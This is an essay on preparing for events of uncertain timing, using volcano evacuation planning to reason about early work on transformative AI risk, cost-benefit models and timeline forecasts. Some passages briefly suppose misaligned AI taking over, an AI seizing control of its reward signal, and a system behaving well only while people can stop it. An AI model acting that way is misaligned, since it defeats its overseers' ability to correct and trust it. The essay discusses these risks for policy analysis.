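# Preparing Now for a Future Event of Uncertain Timing and Nature

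## The question and what it depends on

Governments, companies and individuals sometimes have to decide whether to prepare now for an event that may never happen, whose date nobody knows and whose form nobody can describe well. Pandemics and volcanic eruptions pose this problem to some degree, and transformative artificial intelligence (AI) poses it in full. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation on a large scale, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Some people think work on its dangers should start long before such systems exist. Others think early work is mostly wasted because nobody can yet say what it should be.

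The dispute took shape in the 2010s, when most researchers placed human-level AI decades away. In 2015, Scott Alexander cited a survey of AI researchers on his blog Slate Star Codex whose median date was 2040. Helen Toner (2025), in *'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, recalls an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending the claim that advanced AI had a greater than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Toner, a former board member of the AI company OpenAI, describes two camps. One argued that people should begin preparing because safety research, international agreement on which systems are too dangerous, and better security at AI companies could take years or decades. The other replied that it was too early to worry. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of objections, lists this reply as "Too Far", the view that superintelligent machines are hundreds or thousands of years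 off, so working on them now is a waste of effort. A popular version compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Forecast dates have since moved much closer, but that does not show whether early work helps.

### A town below a volcano

A smaller case makes the terms of the argument clearer. A town sits on the lower slopes of a volcano that has been quiet for centuries. The event is an eruption large enough to threaten the town. Preparation is anything people do before the event to improve its outcome, from putting instruments on the slope to marking an evacuation route. This is broader than the official definition, which is a glossary entry from UNDRR, the United Nations disaster office. *Preparedness* covers the capacity to anticipate, respond to and recover from "likely, imminent or current disasters", which leaves out prevention and any event that nobody would yet call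 likely.

Lead time is how long a preparation takes from start to working order. Warning time is how long before the event the signs become clear enough to make people act. If the lead time is longer than the warning time, the town has to begin before it has a warning, or face the event without that preparation.

About 500,000 people live in the "red zone" of the Phlegraean Fields, a volcanic district on the edge of Naples, where avalanches of hot gas and ash could reach them. *The National Emergency Planning for volcanic risk in the Phlegraean Fields*, from Italy's Civil Protection Department, allows 72 hours to empty the zone: 12 to get ready, 48 to leave and 12 in reserve. It also states that nobody can predict with certainty when, how or where the next eruption will occur. The three days cover only carrying out the plan, which took years to make. The government redrew the zones in 2016,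 the region approved meeting areas and traffic gates in 2018, a national exercise followed in 2019, and in 2023 the region passed a further resolution on the routes out.

Past unrest gives a rough idea of how much warning the district would get. Phillipson, Sobradelo and Gottsmann (2013), in *Global volcanic unrest in the 21st century*, reviewed reports on 228 volcanoes that showed unrest (earthquakes, swelling ground, gas) between January 2000 and July 2011. The median length of unrest before an eruption was 35 days at stratovolcanoes, the steep cone-shaped kind, and about twice as long at large calderas, the wide collapsed craters to which the Phlegraean Fields belong. At complex volcanoes it was two days, based on only three cases. On these medians, a caldera district would probably have time to use a finished plan, but it would not have time to write one.

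However, only about half of the restless stratovolcanoes and calderas in the same data went on to erupt, so a geologist who sees the ground swell still does not know whether an eruption will follow. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines showed signs for slightly more than two months before its huge eruption of June 1991, but according to *FIRE and MUD*, a scientific account of the eruption, the most telling ones came in the last ten days or so. Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia began to throw out ash on 11 September 1985, and on 7 October scientists gave officials a map of where the mudflows would run. The map did not lead anyone to order an evacuation, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Scientists Contend Disaster Warning Often Is Ignored*. On 13 November the mud buried 25,000 people. Officials had received the map five weeks earlier, but if warning time means signs that make people act, it was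 close to zero. Ruiz illustrates why the United Nations definition in UNDRR's *Early warning system* includes communication and preparedness as well as monitoring.

The opposite failure is a false alarm, a warning or preparation followed by no event. In 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe, in the French West Indies, kept more than 70,000 people away from their homes for months. The volcano produced some steam explosions and calmed down, and nobody died. Phillipson and colleagues put the cost at about $300 million at the time, nine-tenths of it for the evacuation and economic recovery. They also quote a later judgement that the evacuation would have saved the lives of a substantial share of the evacuees if a major eruption had come. A false alarm therefore does not show that the decision was a bad one. Rabaul in Papua New Guinea is harder to classify, because volcanic unrest in 1983–85 cost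 the country over $22 million and no eruption followed, but one came ten years later.

One way to weigh such outcomes is by expected value, the sum of all possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the town's volcano has a 10% chance of a large eruption in the next 20 years, half of such eruptions would send an avalanche into the town, and the avalanche would kill 1,000 people. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 50 lives.

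That calculation needs probabilities that people accept. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the probabilities or cannot list the possible outcomes. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the research organisation RAND, defines the term slightly more widely, to include disagreement about how the system works and how to value the results. The uncertainty about a volcano is milder. Researchers studied the last 5,000 years of activity in the Phlegraean Fields and concluded that, if the volcano reawakens, there is a 95% chance of an eruption of average size or smaller. The evacuation plan is based on that figure. Transformative AI has no comparable record from which to estimate probabilities.

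### Three probabilities

In the town's calculation, 10% is the chance that the event happens, and 50% is the chance that it does harm if it happens. The town also needs to know the chance that preparation changes the outcome before it can decide anything. People often call all three "the risk", which causes a good deal of confusion.

Put together, they give the value of preparing:

*value = P(event) × P(harm, if the event comes) × P(preparation averts the harm) × size of the loss − cost*

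If an evacuation plan works four times in five, it prevents 40 of the town's 50 expected deaths. If the only road out washes away whenever the volcano becomes active, the plan saves nobody, however likely an eruption is. Strictly speaking, the plan's effectiveness is the chance of harm without it minus the chance of harm with it. This can be negative, for example if the plan sends people down the valley where the mud will flow.

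There is at least some evidence about what preparing for volcanic eruptions achieves. In the U.S. Geological Survey's *Benefits of Volcano Monitoring Far Outweigh Costs* (1997), the American and Philippine agencies estimate that their forecasts at Pinatubo saved at least 5,000 lives and $250 million of property, at a total cost of about $56 million. The agencies were assessing their own work, and their estimates depend on a guess about what people would have done without a forecast. The Survey concedes that some might have left anyway. But because the eruption happened, investigators could count the dead and see which roofs collapsed.

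For transformative AI, the three numbers differ greatly in how well we can estimate them. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), like many forecasters, thinks it is likely to arrive, and his median year is 2038. His paper *Broad Timelines* sets the threshold for arrival at AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if its goals differed from those people meant it to have), or that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the pace of technological progress. But this threshold mostly measures the size of the change, so AI that doubled the pace of progress without harming anyone would meet it.

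The chance that arrival leads to catastrophe is a separate and heavily disputed question. One objection in *AI Risk Skepticism* is that superintelligence would be benevolent. Someone who believes that can accept the earliest predicted arrival date and still see little to prepare for. Hardly anyone has measured the effect of preparation. No AI counterpart to the Pinatubo figures can exist yet, because nobody has been through the event, prepared or unprepared.

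Slate Star Codex has an unusually clear example of someone who is confident that an event will happen but much less sure that preparing now will help. Alexander made his case for early work in five claims and gave each of the first three more than 95%: that people will eventually build human-level AI, that far more capable AI will follow, and that human survival will then depend on whether its goals match ours. He gave only about 50% to the other two, that useful research is possible now and that people should therefore start. The list doesn't include how likely the AI's goals are to differ from ours, so it gives no probability of catastrophe. His commenters mostly accepted the first three claims, but many still saw no point in worrying yet. They asked what Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, could have done about computer hacking in 1945, and suggested he would have advised locking the punch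 cards in a box where German spies could not read them. They doubted that early preparation would work, and a better forecast of when AI will arrive would not answer that objection.

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) points out that the Mars comparison implies that the problem is distant, that the risk is easy to manage, and that people would hardly try to move billions of humans to Mars in the first place. Companies are trying to build very capable AI, so at least that last part of the comparison fails.

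Many people class transformative AI as a "low-probability, high-impact" event, but the low probability could be the chance that it arrives, the chance that it then causes a catastrophe, or the chance that early work helps. In one invented case, an event has a 90% chance of coming, a 10% chance of catastrophe if it comes, and a remedy that averts one catastrophe in ten. In another, the event has a 1% chance of coming, a 90% chance of catastrophe if it does, and a remedy that always works. The chance that the remedy averts a catastrophe is 0.9% in both cases. For the rare event, the sensible course is to keep the remedy ready and watch. For the likely event, you would learn little by watching, and the money should probably go on finding a better remedy. Transformative AI looks more like the likely event in its chance of arriving, but the chance of catastrophe and the chance that early work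 helps may or may not be low.

Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the mountain next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as if it won't because the experts also think it credible that it won't. Ord is right that this is irresponsible. But the example is persuasive partly because the mayor is unsure only about whether the mountain will erupt. Everyone knows what an eruption does to a town and that people who leave in time survive. A mayor who was unsure of both those things would have a harder decision, and would be closer to the position of a government thinking about AI.

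### Four kinds of preparation

Preparations also differ in what they cost and in how easily people can undo them. The table gives rough judgements.

| Kind | Examples | Cost | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Seismometers on the slope; regular tests of what AI systems can do | Low | High: the town can stop at any time |
| General capacity | Geologists with portable instruments; people who understand AI; legal authority to act | Moderate, year after year | Fairly high: people and money can move to other work, but a lost team takes years to rebuild |
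| Specific measures | Evacuation of the red zone; a safeguard that suits one design of AI | Often high | Low: nobody recovers the money if the event takes another form |
| Restrictions on the technology | None for a volcano; for AI, a licence requirement or a ban on training the largest systems | Small for the government, perhaps very large in lost benefits | Mixed: lawmakers can repeal the rule, but the delay is permanent |

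Watching and general capacity are general-purpose preparation, which is useful whatever form the event takes, while specific preparation helps only if the event takes the form people expected. Restrictions can be general, such as a power to halt any dangerous project, or specific, such as a ban on one training method. The comparison with a volcano doesn't hold for restrictions, because restricting AI could make the event less likely or delay it, and no rule can do that to an eruption.

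The Pinatubo accounts show how widely the costs of preparation and response can differ. The scientists' response and forecast in 1991 cost under $1.5 million. The earlier studies and portable instruments that made them possible cost about $15 million, on a rough estimate. Evacuating, housing and feeding people cost about $40 million. Nobody would have spent that $40 million every year of the volcano's 500 years of dormancy, but the portable instruments were easier to justify because the Survey could take them to any volcano that became active.

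This is why "prepare now" can be right for one kind of preparation and wrong for another, even when everyone agrees on the odds. The Italian plan for Vesuvius, on the other side of Naples, starts each measure when its lead time and cost require, rather than treating preparation as a single choice. Monitoring is continuous. According to the Civil Protection Department's *Are you prepared?*, the slowest jobs, such as moving hospital patients, prisoners and farm animals, begin in the "pre-alarm" phase. The rest of the population has to leave only at the "alarm", and the department tells residents that even then an eruption may not follow.

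Much the same is true of AI, though there is less agreement about the timetable. Ord lists founding a research field and completing a PhD among the things that pay off only after a number of years, so anyone who wants trained people ready has to start early. Starting early helps less with a safeguard for one particular design if that design is still a guess. A ban gives up benefits from the first day, but passing a law also takes time, and a government that waits for unmistakable signs may not have enough time left to pass one. A person could consistently want more testing of AI systems this year and oppose a ban this year.

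## The argument from small chances and large losses

People who want to start early on AI argue that the possible loss is so large that even a small chance of preventing it justifies the work. They don't usually claim that early work will probably succeed. Multiplying the probabilities of the five claims Alexander made in 2015 gives the chance that his whole argument holds.

| Claim | His confidence | Chance that everything so far holds |
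|---|---|---|
| People will eventually build human-level AI | over 95% | 95% |
| AI far above human level will follow | over 95% | 90% |
| Human survival will then depend on that AI's goals matching ours | over 95% | 86% |
| Useful research is possible now | about 50% | 43% |
| Leaving it until later is unwise | about 50% | 21% |

The result is about one in five. This is slightly too low, because he put the first three claims above 95%, but even certainty about those three would only raise it to 25%. The calculation assumes that each figure is the chance of a claim being true if the ones above it are.

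Alexander still thought some work was worth funding, mainly because it would cost so little. He pointed out that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from one fight as the world had ever spent on AI risk. A $10 million research programme that achieves nothing unless all five claims hold would break even if it were worth about $47 million when they do, a small sum when human survival is at stake. He was asking for "armchair work" by philosophers, mathematicians and AI researchers, and said civilisation need not sink all its resources into the problem.

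It is odd to include the fifth claim when multiplying probabilities, because it is a judgement about what to do, and whether it is right depends on the cost. Someone who thinks research has an even chance of being useful should probably support paying a few salaries for it, but could reasonably refuse to spend a tenth of the economy on it.

In support of the fourth claim, Alexander argued that researchers could study problems that many AI designs would share. People who can press a button to stimulate certain parts of their brain through electrodes will do so thousands of times an hour and neglect everything else. A machine that maximises a reward signal might likewise seize control of the signal, and researchers can study that possibility without knowing how a future system will be designed.

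For the fifth, he argued that AI might pass from human level to far beyond it within months or days, which would leave later researchers too little time. Tests on weaker systems could also mislead them, because a system might behave well only while people could stop it. And some problems take a long time to solve. Philosophers had spent 345 years on Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, without finding a general solution. The median forecast put human-level AI 25 years away. None of this was evidence that such research would reduce the danger, which may be why he kept his estimate at 50%.

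### Eight hundred thousand expected lives

The same reasoning is often put as a sum. It is the volcano town's formula with the chance of the event and the chance of harm merged into one number, and the cost left out for the moment:

*expected lives saved = chance of catastrophe × lives at stake × fraction of that chance that preparation removes*

If AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 80 million lives. A programme that cuts the chance by a hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%, saves a hundredth of that, or 800,000 expected lives, which few public programmes could match.

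But the assumption that the programme removes one hundredth of the risk is invented. If it removes a millionth, it saves 80 expected lives, and if it removes a billionth, it saves less than a tenth of one. People argue about whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 50%, which changes the expected number of lives saved fiftyfold. Reasonable guesses about how much the programme reduces the risk could differ by a factor of a million, and nobody has a measurement that would narrow them down.

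The work could also raise the risk. Safety research might help companies build dangerous systems sooner, or give people false confidence in a safeguard. If a programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one hundredth and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected number of lives saved falls from 800,000 to 160,000. At even odds, it falls to zero. A figure like 800,000 therefore mostly reflects somebody's guess about how well the work will go.

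### The asteroid and the Mars colony

Andrew Ng, the source of the Mars comparison and then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, thought that nobody could usefully reduce the risk yet. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might have to deal with it in hundreds of years, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he used the comparison again at a San Francisco conference in March 2016. Ng was claiming both that the problem was very distant and that he wouldn't know how to work on it. Few forecasters would now give dates like his, but someone who expects the problem sooner could still object that work on it isn't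 productive yet.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered the objection that superintelligent AI is too far off to worry about. He asked whether we would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. He expects that a worldwide emergency project would start at once, because nobody could say in advance how much time the solution would need. Russell also compared developing AI without preparing for its risks to moving the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe.

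The economist Robin Hanson rejected the asteroid comparison in *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020), his review of the book that Russell took the article from. Hanson thinks the warning is only that some sort of "thing" will "interact" with us at some future time, and people will know a lot more about it a decade beforehand. He compares it to a warning in the year 1500 about nuclear weapons. He thinks it is usually best in such cases to collect general resources and wait.

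Hanson is right that an asteroid is a much easier case. Astronomers can calculate its path, so they know when it would hit and can use the same physics to work out how to deflect it. On a rough straight-line calculation, moving the asteroid aside by the Earth's radius, about 6,400 km, means changing its speed by 20 centimetres per second with one year to go, but by only 2 centimetres per second with ten years to go. Nobody can do a similar calculation of how much an early start would help with AI.

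Suppose instead that astronomers announced that an object might reach Earth between 2040 and 2100. They couldn't tell whether it was rock or gas, and a rocket might push it away or break it into a hundred pieces that would all hit us. People would surely build telescopes and train more astronomers, but I doubt many would vote to build the rocket.

Russell's point partly holds despite this objection. Not knowing how long preparation will take is a reason to begin sooner, and that time is even less certain for making AI safe than for deflecting an asteroid. The comparison with 1500 is also harsh, because nobody then knew that atoms had nuclei, whereas Russell was writing about machines that already pursued objectives people had given them. Hanson is himself making a forecast when he expects a decade of better knowledge.

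Hanson makes a more damaging point about how much Russell asks for. Russell quotes Alexander's remark that sceptics and believers both want a few bright people to start on the problem. He then asks the whole field to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives and instead build machines that infer what humans want from data on human behaviour. Hanson calls this a huge request for which Russell has not made a remotely sufficient case. Future AI might, for example, consist of many small services, none of which acts on the whole world. The asteroid example may justify having a few bright people start on the problem, but it does not justify rebuilding the field around one guess about what will go wrong.

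### How much an economist would spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to answer that question, starting with covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP (the country's annual output) in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual output per person.

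In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for a period of some years. At the end of it, a single catastrophe either kills everyone or doesn't, and survivors live out their lives. Spending lowers the risk like this:

*risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−αx)]*

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, x is the amount spent and α is how effective the spending is. Because of the exponential, each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. Spending is optimal when one more dollar spent on safety is worth as much as one more dollar spent on consumption.

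For his baseline, Jones sets the risk at 1% and the period at ten years. He assumes that money can remove half of the risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. He gives no weight to future generations. The best spending comes out at 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The answer moves a good deal when he changes one assumption at a time:

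| Change to the baseline | Best spending per year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| Catastrophe due in 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones also works out when it is best to spend nothing. This is the case when the product of three numbers is below one: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and the value, in years of GDP, of the lives that the removable risk threatens. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If safety spending were one-fifth as effective, it would be 0.6. The best amount falls abruptly, from 7.2% of income when a year's GDP would eliminate 20% of the removable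 risk to nothing when it would eliminate 10%.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he raised the highest possible risk from 2% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, but 12.8% of the runs still gave zero. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said he couldn't name the exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

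I trust the direction of this result more than the numbers. Jones has no data on how well safety spending works, so he has to make an assumption. In his simulations, spending a year's GDP is equally likely to eliminate any share of the removable risk from 0 to 99%, so there is only about a one in ten chance that the share is below 10%. Someone with Ng's doubts would put most of the probability below 10%, and would find far more often that the optimal spending is zero.

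The model also doesn't show whether to start early. It puts all the spending in one period before a catastrophe whose date is known, so a dollar spent in the first year does as much good as one spent in the ninth. Jones shows that a modest risk can justify a very large budget if the spending is effective, but not that anyone should spend the money now, when researchers may know least about what to buy.

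### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough loss can justify spending on a small chance, it is hard to say what chance would be too small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, raised this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A few symbols can describe an enormous number, so the size of a promised reward can grow much faster than its probability shrinks.

In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the problem with a story. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Blaise Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him, the mugger will use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, far more than the one he would give up, so he hands over the wallet. Most people think he has made a mistake, but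 it is hard to identify what the mistake is.

Critics say that work on AI risk makes the same mistake. The usual answer is that the chance of catastrophe isn't tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a blog post, reports that people who work in AI safety put the chance of human extinction within ten years at, for example, 10%, 20% or 50%. Their estimates may be high because they chose the field out of worry, but even a chance far below 50% would be too large for the comparison with Pascal's mugging to hold.

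However, this answer uses the wrong probability. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* explains why with another story. God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger says he can fix the coin in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you should still keep your wallet, because the chance that paying him changes anything is tiny. The post then claims that the chance of making a difference is high enough for AI, since you are at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. That seems weak to me, because being able to reach a president doesn't mean you know what to tell him.

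A better reply, from commenters on the post, is that the argument is usually about what a society should do. A government has a far better chance of changing the outcome than one person, and many tiny contributions can add up to a real reduction in the risk.

*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests, as a cautious rule, that nobody should dismiss a chance of one in a million or more as too small to matter. An airliner's engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and such failures cause a fatal crash less than once in a million flights. Pilots still rehearse for engine failures, and passengers don't think this is foolish.

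Any fixed cut-off gives different answers depending on how people divide up the activity. The 800,000-life programme passes this one, because it has a 1% × 1/100 chance, or one in 10,000, of making the difference. But if 10,000 people share the work equally, each has a one in 100 million chance, which is far below the cut-off. It would be inconsistent to approve of the programme but tell every member not to work on it. Similarly, crossing a road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of injury, by the post's rough estimate, but doing it daily for 50 years carries a risk of about one in seven.

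One commenter suggested looking at where the number comes from instead. A one-in-a-trillion chance based on good astronomical records can be taken at face value, while a made-up number could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. I think this test is more useful, and AI work does less well on it. The chance that a programme makes a difference is probably above one in a million, but nobody can show this.

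In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) argue that Pascal can refuse the mugger without setting a probability below which he ignores all chances. They compare the mugger to the god in Pascal's wager. Other gods are possible, and one of them might punish the very belief that the first rewards. Likewise, Pascal can discount the mugger's offer if refusing it leaves him open to equally unlikely rewards that he hasn't thought of. This reasoning counts against early work on AI only if people have no more reason to expect the work to help than to harm. Someone who can explain how a particular project would reduce the danger, and has looked for ways it could backfire, has a better reason to act than Pascal has to pay the mugger.

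### Other dangers and other uses of the money

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues that, contrary to intuition, we should sometimes spend less on reducing any one danger when the world is more dangerous. His simple model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 4*v* if the risk is 20% per century and nearly 1,000*v* if it is 0.1%.

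In this model, surviving the present century is worth *v*/*r*, which is the value of the century itself plus the expected value of the future. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*. The reduction is worth the product of these two amounts, which is *f* × *v* because *r* cancels out. Halving a risk of 20% is therefore worth as much as halving a risk of 2%, and no reduction in this century's risk can be worth more than *v*, the value of one century.

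High background risk lowers the value of cutting a risk by a fixed number of percentage points. If AI is the only danger, the programme that reduces the risk from AI from 1% to 0.99% is worth a year of existence for the whole human race. If other dangers bring the total risk to 20% per century, the same cut is worth a twentieth as much, about 18 days, because many of the futures that the programme saves from AI end soon afterwards for some other reason.

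Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing such risks has astronomical value, far beyond that of any other good cause. He leaves the more ordinary case for reducing them mostly intact. The 800,000 expected lives and the lives in Jones's baseline are all those of people alive today, so dangers in later centuries hardly affect either figure.

An exception arises when the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. Surviving the dangerous period is then worth far more. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. It is worth 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and only 0.1 if it lasts fifty.

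The later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, illustrates this with an example. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but a long life ahead if they survive, should spend heavily on surviving. If they faced the same daily chance for a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and would be better off enjoying the time. Thorstad doubts that humanity is in the weekend case, because the technology that made the world dangerous will keep getting more powerful. But he sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks, which is a large omission for work on AI.

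Early work also has to compete with other uses of the money. Suppose a health charity can save a life for $5,000, so that $100 million saves 20,000 people. An AI safety programme of the same cost saves as many people in expectation if it removes one part in 4,000 of a 1% risk to everyone alive. If it removes a hundredth of the risk, it saves 40 times as many people as the charity, and if it removes one part in 100,000, it saves a twenty-fifth as many. By the American standard of $10 million per life, the programme would need to save only ten expected lives, which means removing one part in eight million of the risk. It could pass that test easily and still be a poor use of charitable money. Jones doesn't address this problem because he compares spending on safety only with ordinary consumption.

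In 2015, Alexander responded by asking what better use people had in mind for the money, given how much they were spending on boxing. His argument is stronger when the alternative is boxing than when it is a charity with a record of saving lives. Money may not have been the main constraint, however. After Elon Musk gave $10 million to the field that year, some people in it told Alexander that funding was no longer the most important bottleneck. He thought the field lacked enough able philosophers, mathematicians, neuroscientists and AI researchers, all of whom had other work they could be doing.

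## When the date is unknown

When those people should have changed jobs depends partly on how long the new work takes. If transformative AI arrives in 2038, a twelve-year project has to start by 2026, while a one-year project can wait until 2037. Two people can agree on the arrival date and still disagree about whether to start now if one is thinking of an international treaty and the other of a software fix.

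Hanson accepts this rule, although he thinks most work on AI risk is premature. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, he said it makes sense to build up a research field only when the time this takes roughly matches the time left before people need it. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away, so he considered it too early to build up the field. Under the same rule, someone who expects human-level AI in fifteen years should already be starting any field that takes fifteen years to build.

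Since nobody knows the arrival date, nobody can do the subtraction. But people can estimate the chance that the work will be ready in time:

*expected value = value if ready in time × P(arrival comes after start date + lead time)*

Ord reasons this way about whether to write another book. He thinks a book needs about five years to have an effect, including planning, writing, the publisher's schedule and a year or more for people to read it. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the book's expected value is about 80% of what it would be if he were sure of having enough time. He used to think there was no time for another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

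The formula is crude. It assigns no value to late work, though half-finished research may still help. It also assigns the same value to all work finished in time, though research finished ten years early gives other people time to build on it.

### Forecasts a century wide

Ord's median forecast is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He therefore sees about a 10% chance of arrival before 2029 and about a 10% chance of no arrival before 2126. He calls this a broad timeline because it spreads probability over many years, and he thinks everyone should have one.

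One of his reasons is that well-informed people disagree so much. If your forecast is narrow, you are assuming that almost nobody who disagrees with you sees the matter more clearly than you do, but someone who is your equal will do so half the time. The other is that individual forecasters are very unsure themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for expecting AI early. He considers 2028 the most likely year, but he gives AI only a 27% chance of arriving by then and a 10% chance of arriving more than 25 years from now. In a 2023 collection of forecasts by the research organisation Epoch AI, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

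The argument from disagreement is probably the weaker of the two, because many forecasters have already taken each other's views into account. One commenter on Ord's essay, who had talked to a wide range of people, reported that deferring to them widened the forecast only slightly. Kokotajlo's own forecast would be wide enough to make planning difficult even if everyone agreed with him.

Forecasters also mean different things by arrival. These are the forecasts that Ord had collected by March 2026, with his own:

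| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic (January 2025) | AI is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026–27 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcast host | AI learns on the job as easily as a human, for any white-collar work | Median 2032 |
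| Toby Ord | AI could take over the world if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | AI fully automates remote work | Median 2045 |

Kokotajlo's threshold is a level of AI capability, while Ord's also includes AI's effects on the world. Companies and laboratories would need time to put an expert-level AI to use, so Kokotajlo's date could come some years before Ord's even if both men were right. Ord compares the problem to hikers walking up into a cloud, who can't say which step took them inside it but were still right to pack ropes before they set out.

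These dates also change a lot. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average predicted time until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever a person can) fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year period. Since 2023, Kokotajlo has moved his dates later and Erdil has moved his earlier.

During 2025 many experts came to expect slower progress. One technical reason, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, was that more than two-thirds of the improvement in "reasoning" models came from letting them think for longer, which companies could not repeat without many more chips. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin admits that his explanation of this shift may be the worst-timed thing he has ever published. The programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would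 need another decade to work, but two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his own profession. Ord changed his mind much less, because his forecast was already wide enough to allow for both slow and fast progress. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, he still thought transformative AI was probably a decade away.

### What a year's delay costs

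Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential terms. The forecast implies a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the present term, which ends in January 2029, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The next term is the most likely, but a government that planned only for that term would ignore 65% of the probability.

Suppose a government programme takes four years. If it starts in January 2027, it finishes in January 2031, halfway through the next term. If the 35% is spread evenly over that term, the chance that AI arrives before the programme finishes is 28% plus 17.5%, or 45.5%. For a programme that finishes in January 2033, the chance is 63%.

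| Start | Finish | Chance of being in time | How much better the work must be to justify waiting one more year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | January 2031 | 54.5% | 19% |
| January 2028 | January 2032 | 45.75% | 24% |
| January 2029 | January 2033 | 37% | 10% |
| January 2030 | January 2034 | 33.75% | 11% |

The last column compares each chance with the one below it. Since 54.5 divided by 45.75 is 1.19, starting in 2028 is worthwhile only if the extra year makes the work about 19% better. That could happen if researchers are quickly learning what to work on, but it is unlikely if officials are just putting off hiring. The figure drops for programmes that finish in 2033 or later, because Kokotajlo puts much less probability on each of those years.

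Spreading the probability evenly makes the programme look slightly better than it should. Kokotajlo's median year is 2030, so he must think there is at least a 50% chance of arrival by the end of that year, not 45.5%. If the chance of being in time in January 2031 is 50%, the delay has to improve the work by about 15% to be worthwhile. The choice of forecaster matters much more. Ord's forecast puts roughly four percentage points on each year around 2031, and on his numbers the same delay is worthwhile if it improves the work by just 5%.

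Ord warns officials against two mistakes with such numbers. One is to pick whichever date suits them on the grounds that some experts find it credible, as the mayor below the volcano does in his example. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to go away. He thinks it almost certainly won't until the event is upon us, when only the crudest responses will still be possible.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* gives the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a one. At the start, you should expect to need 20 rolls, and you would still be right to expect 20 more just before the roll that ends the game.

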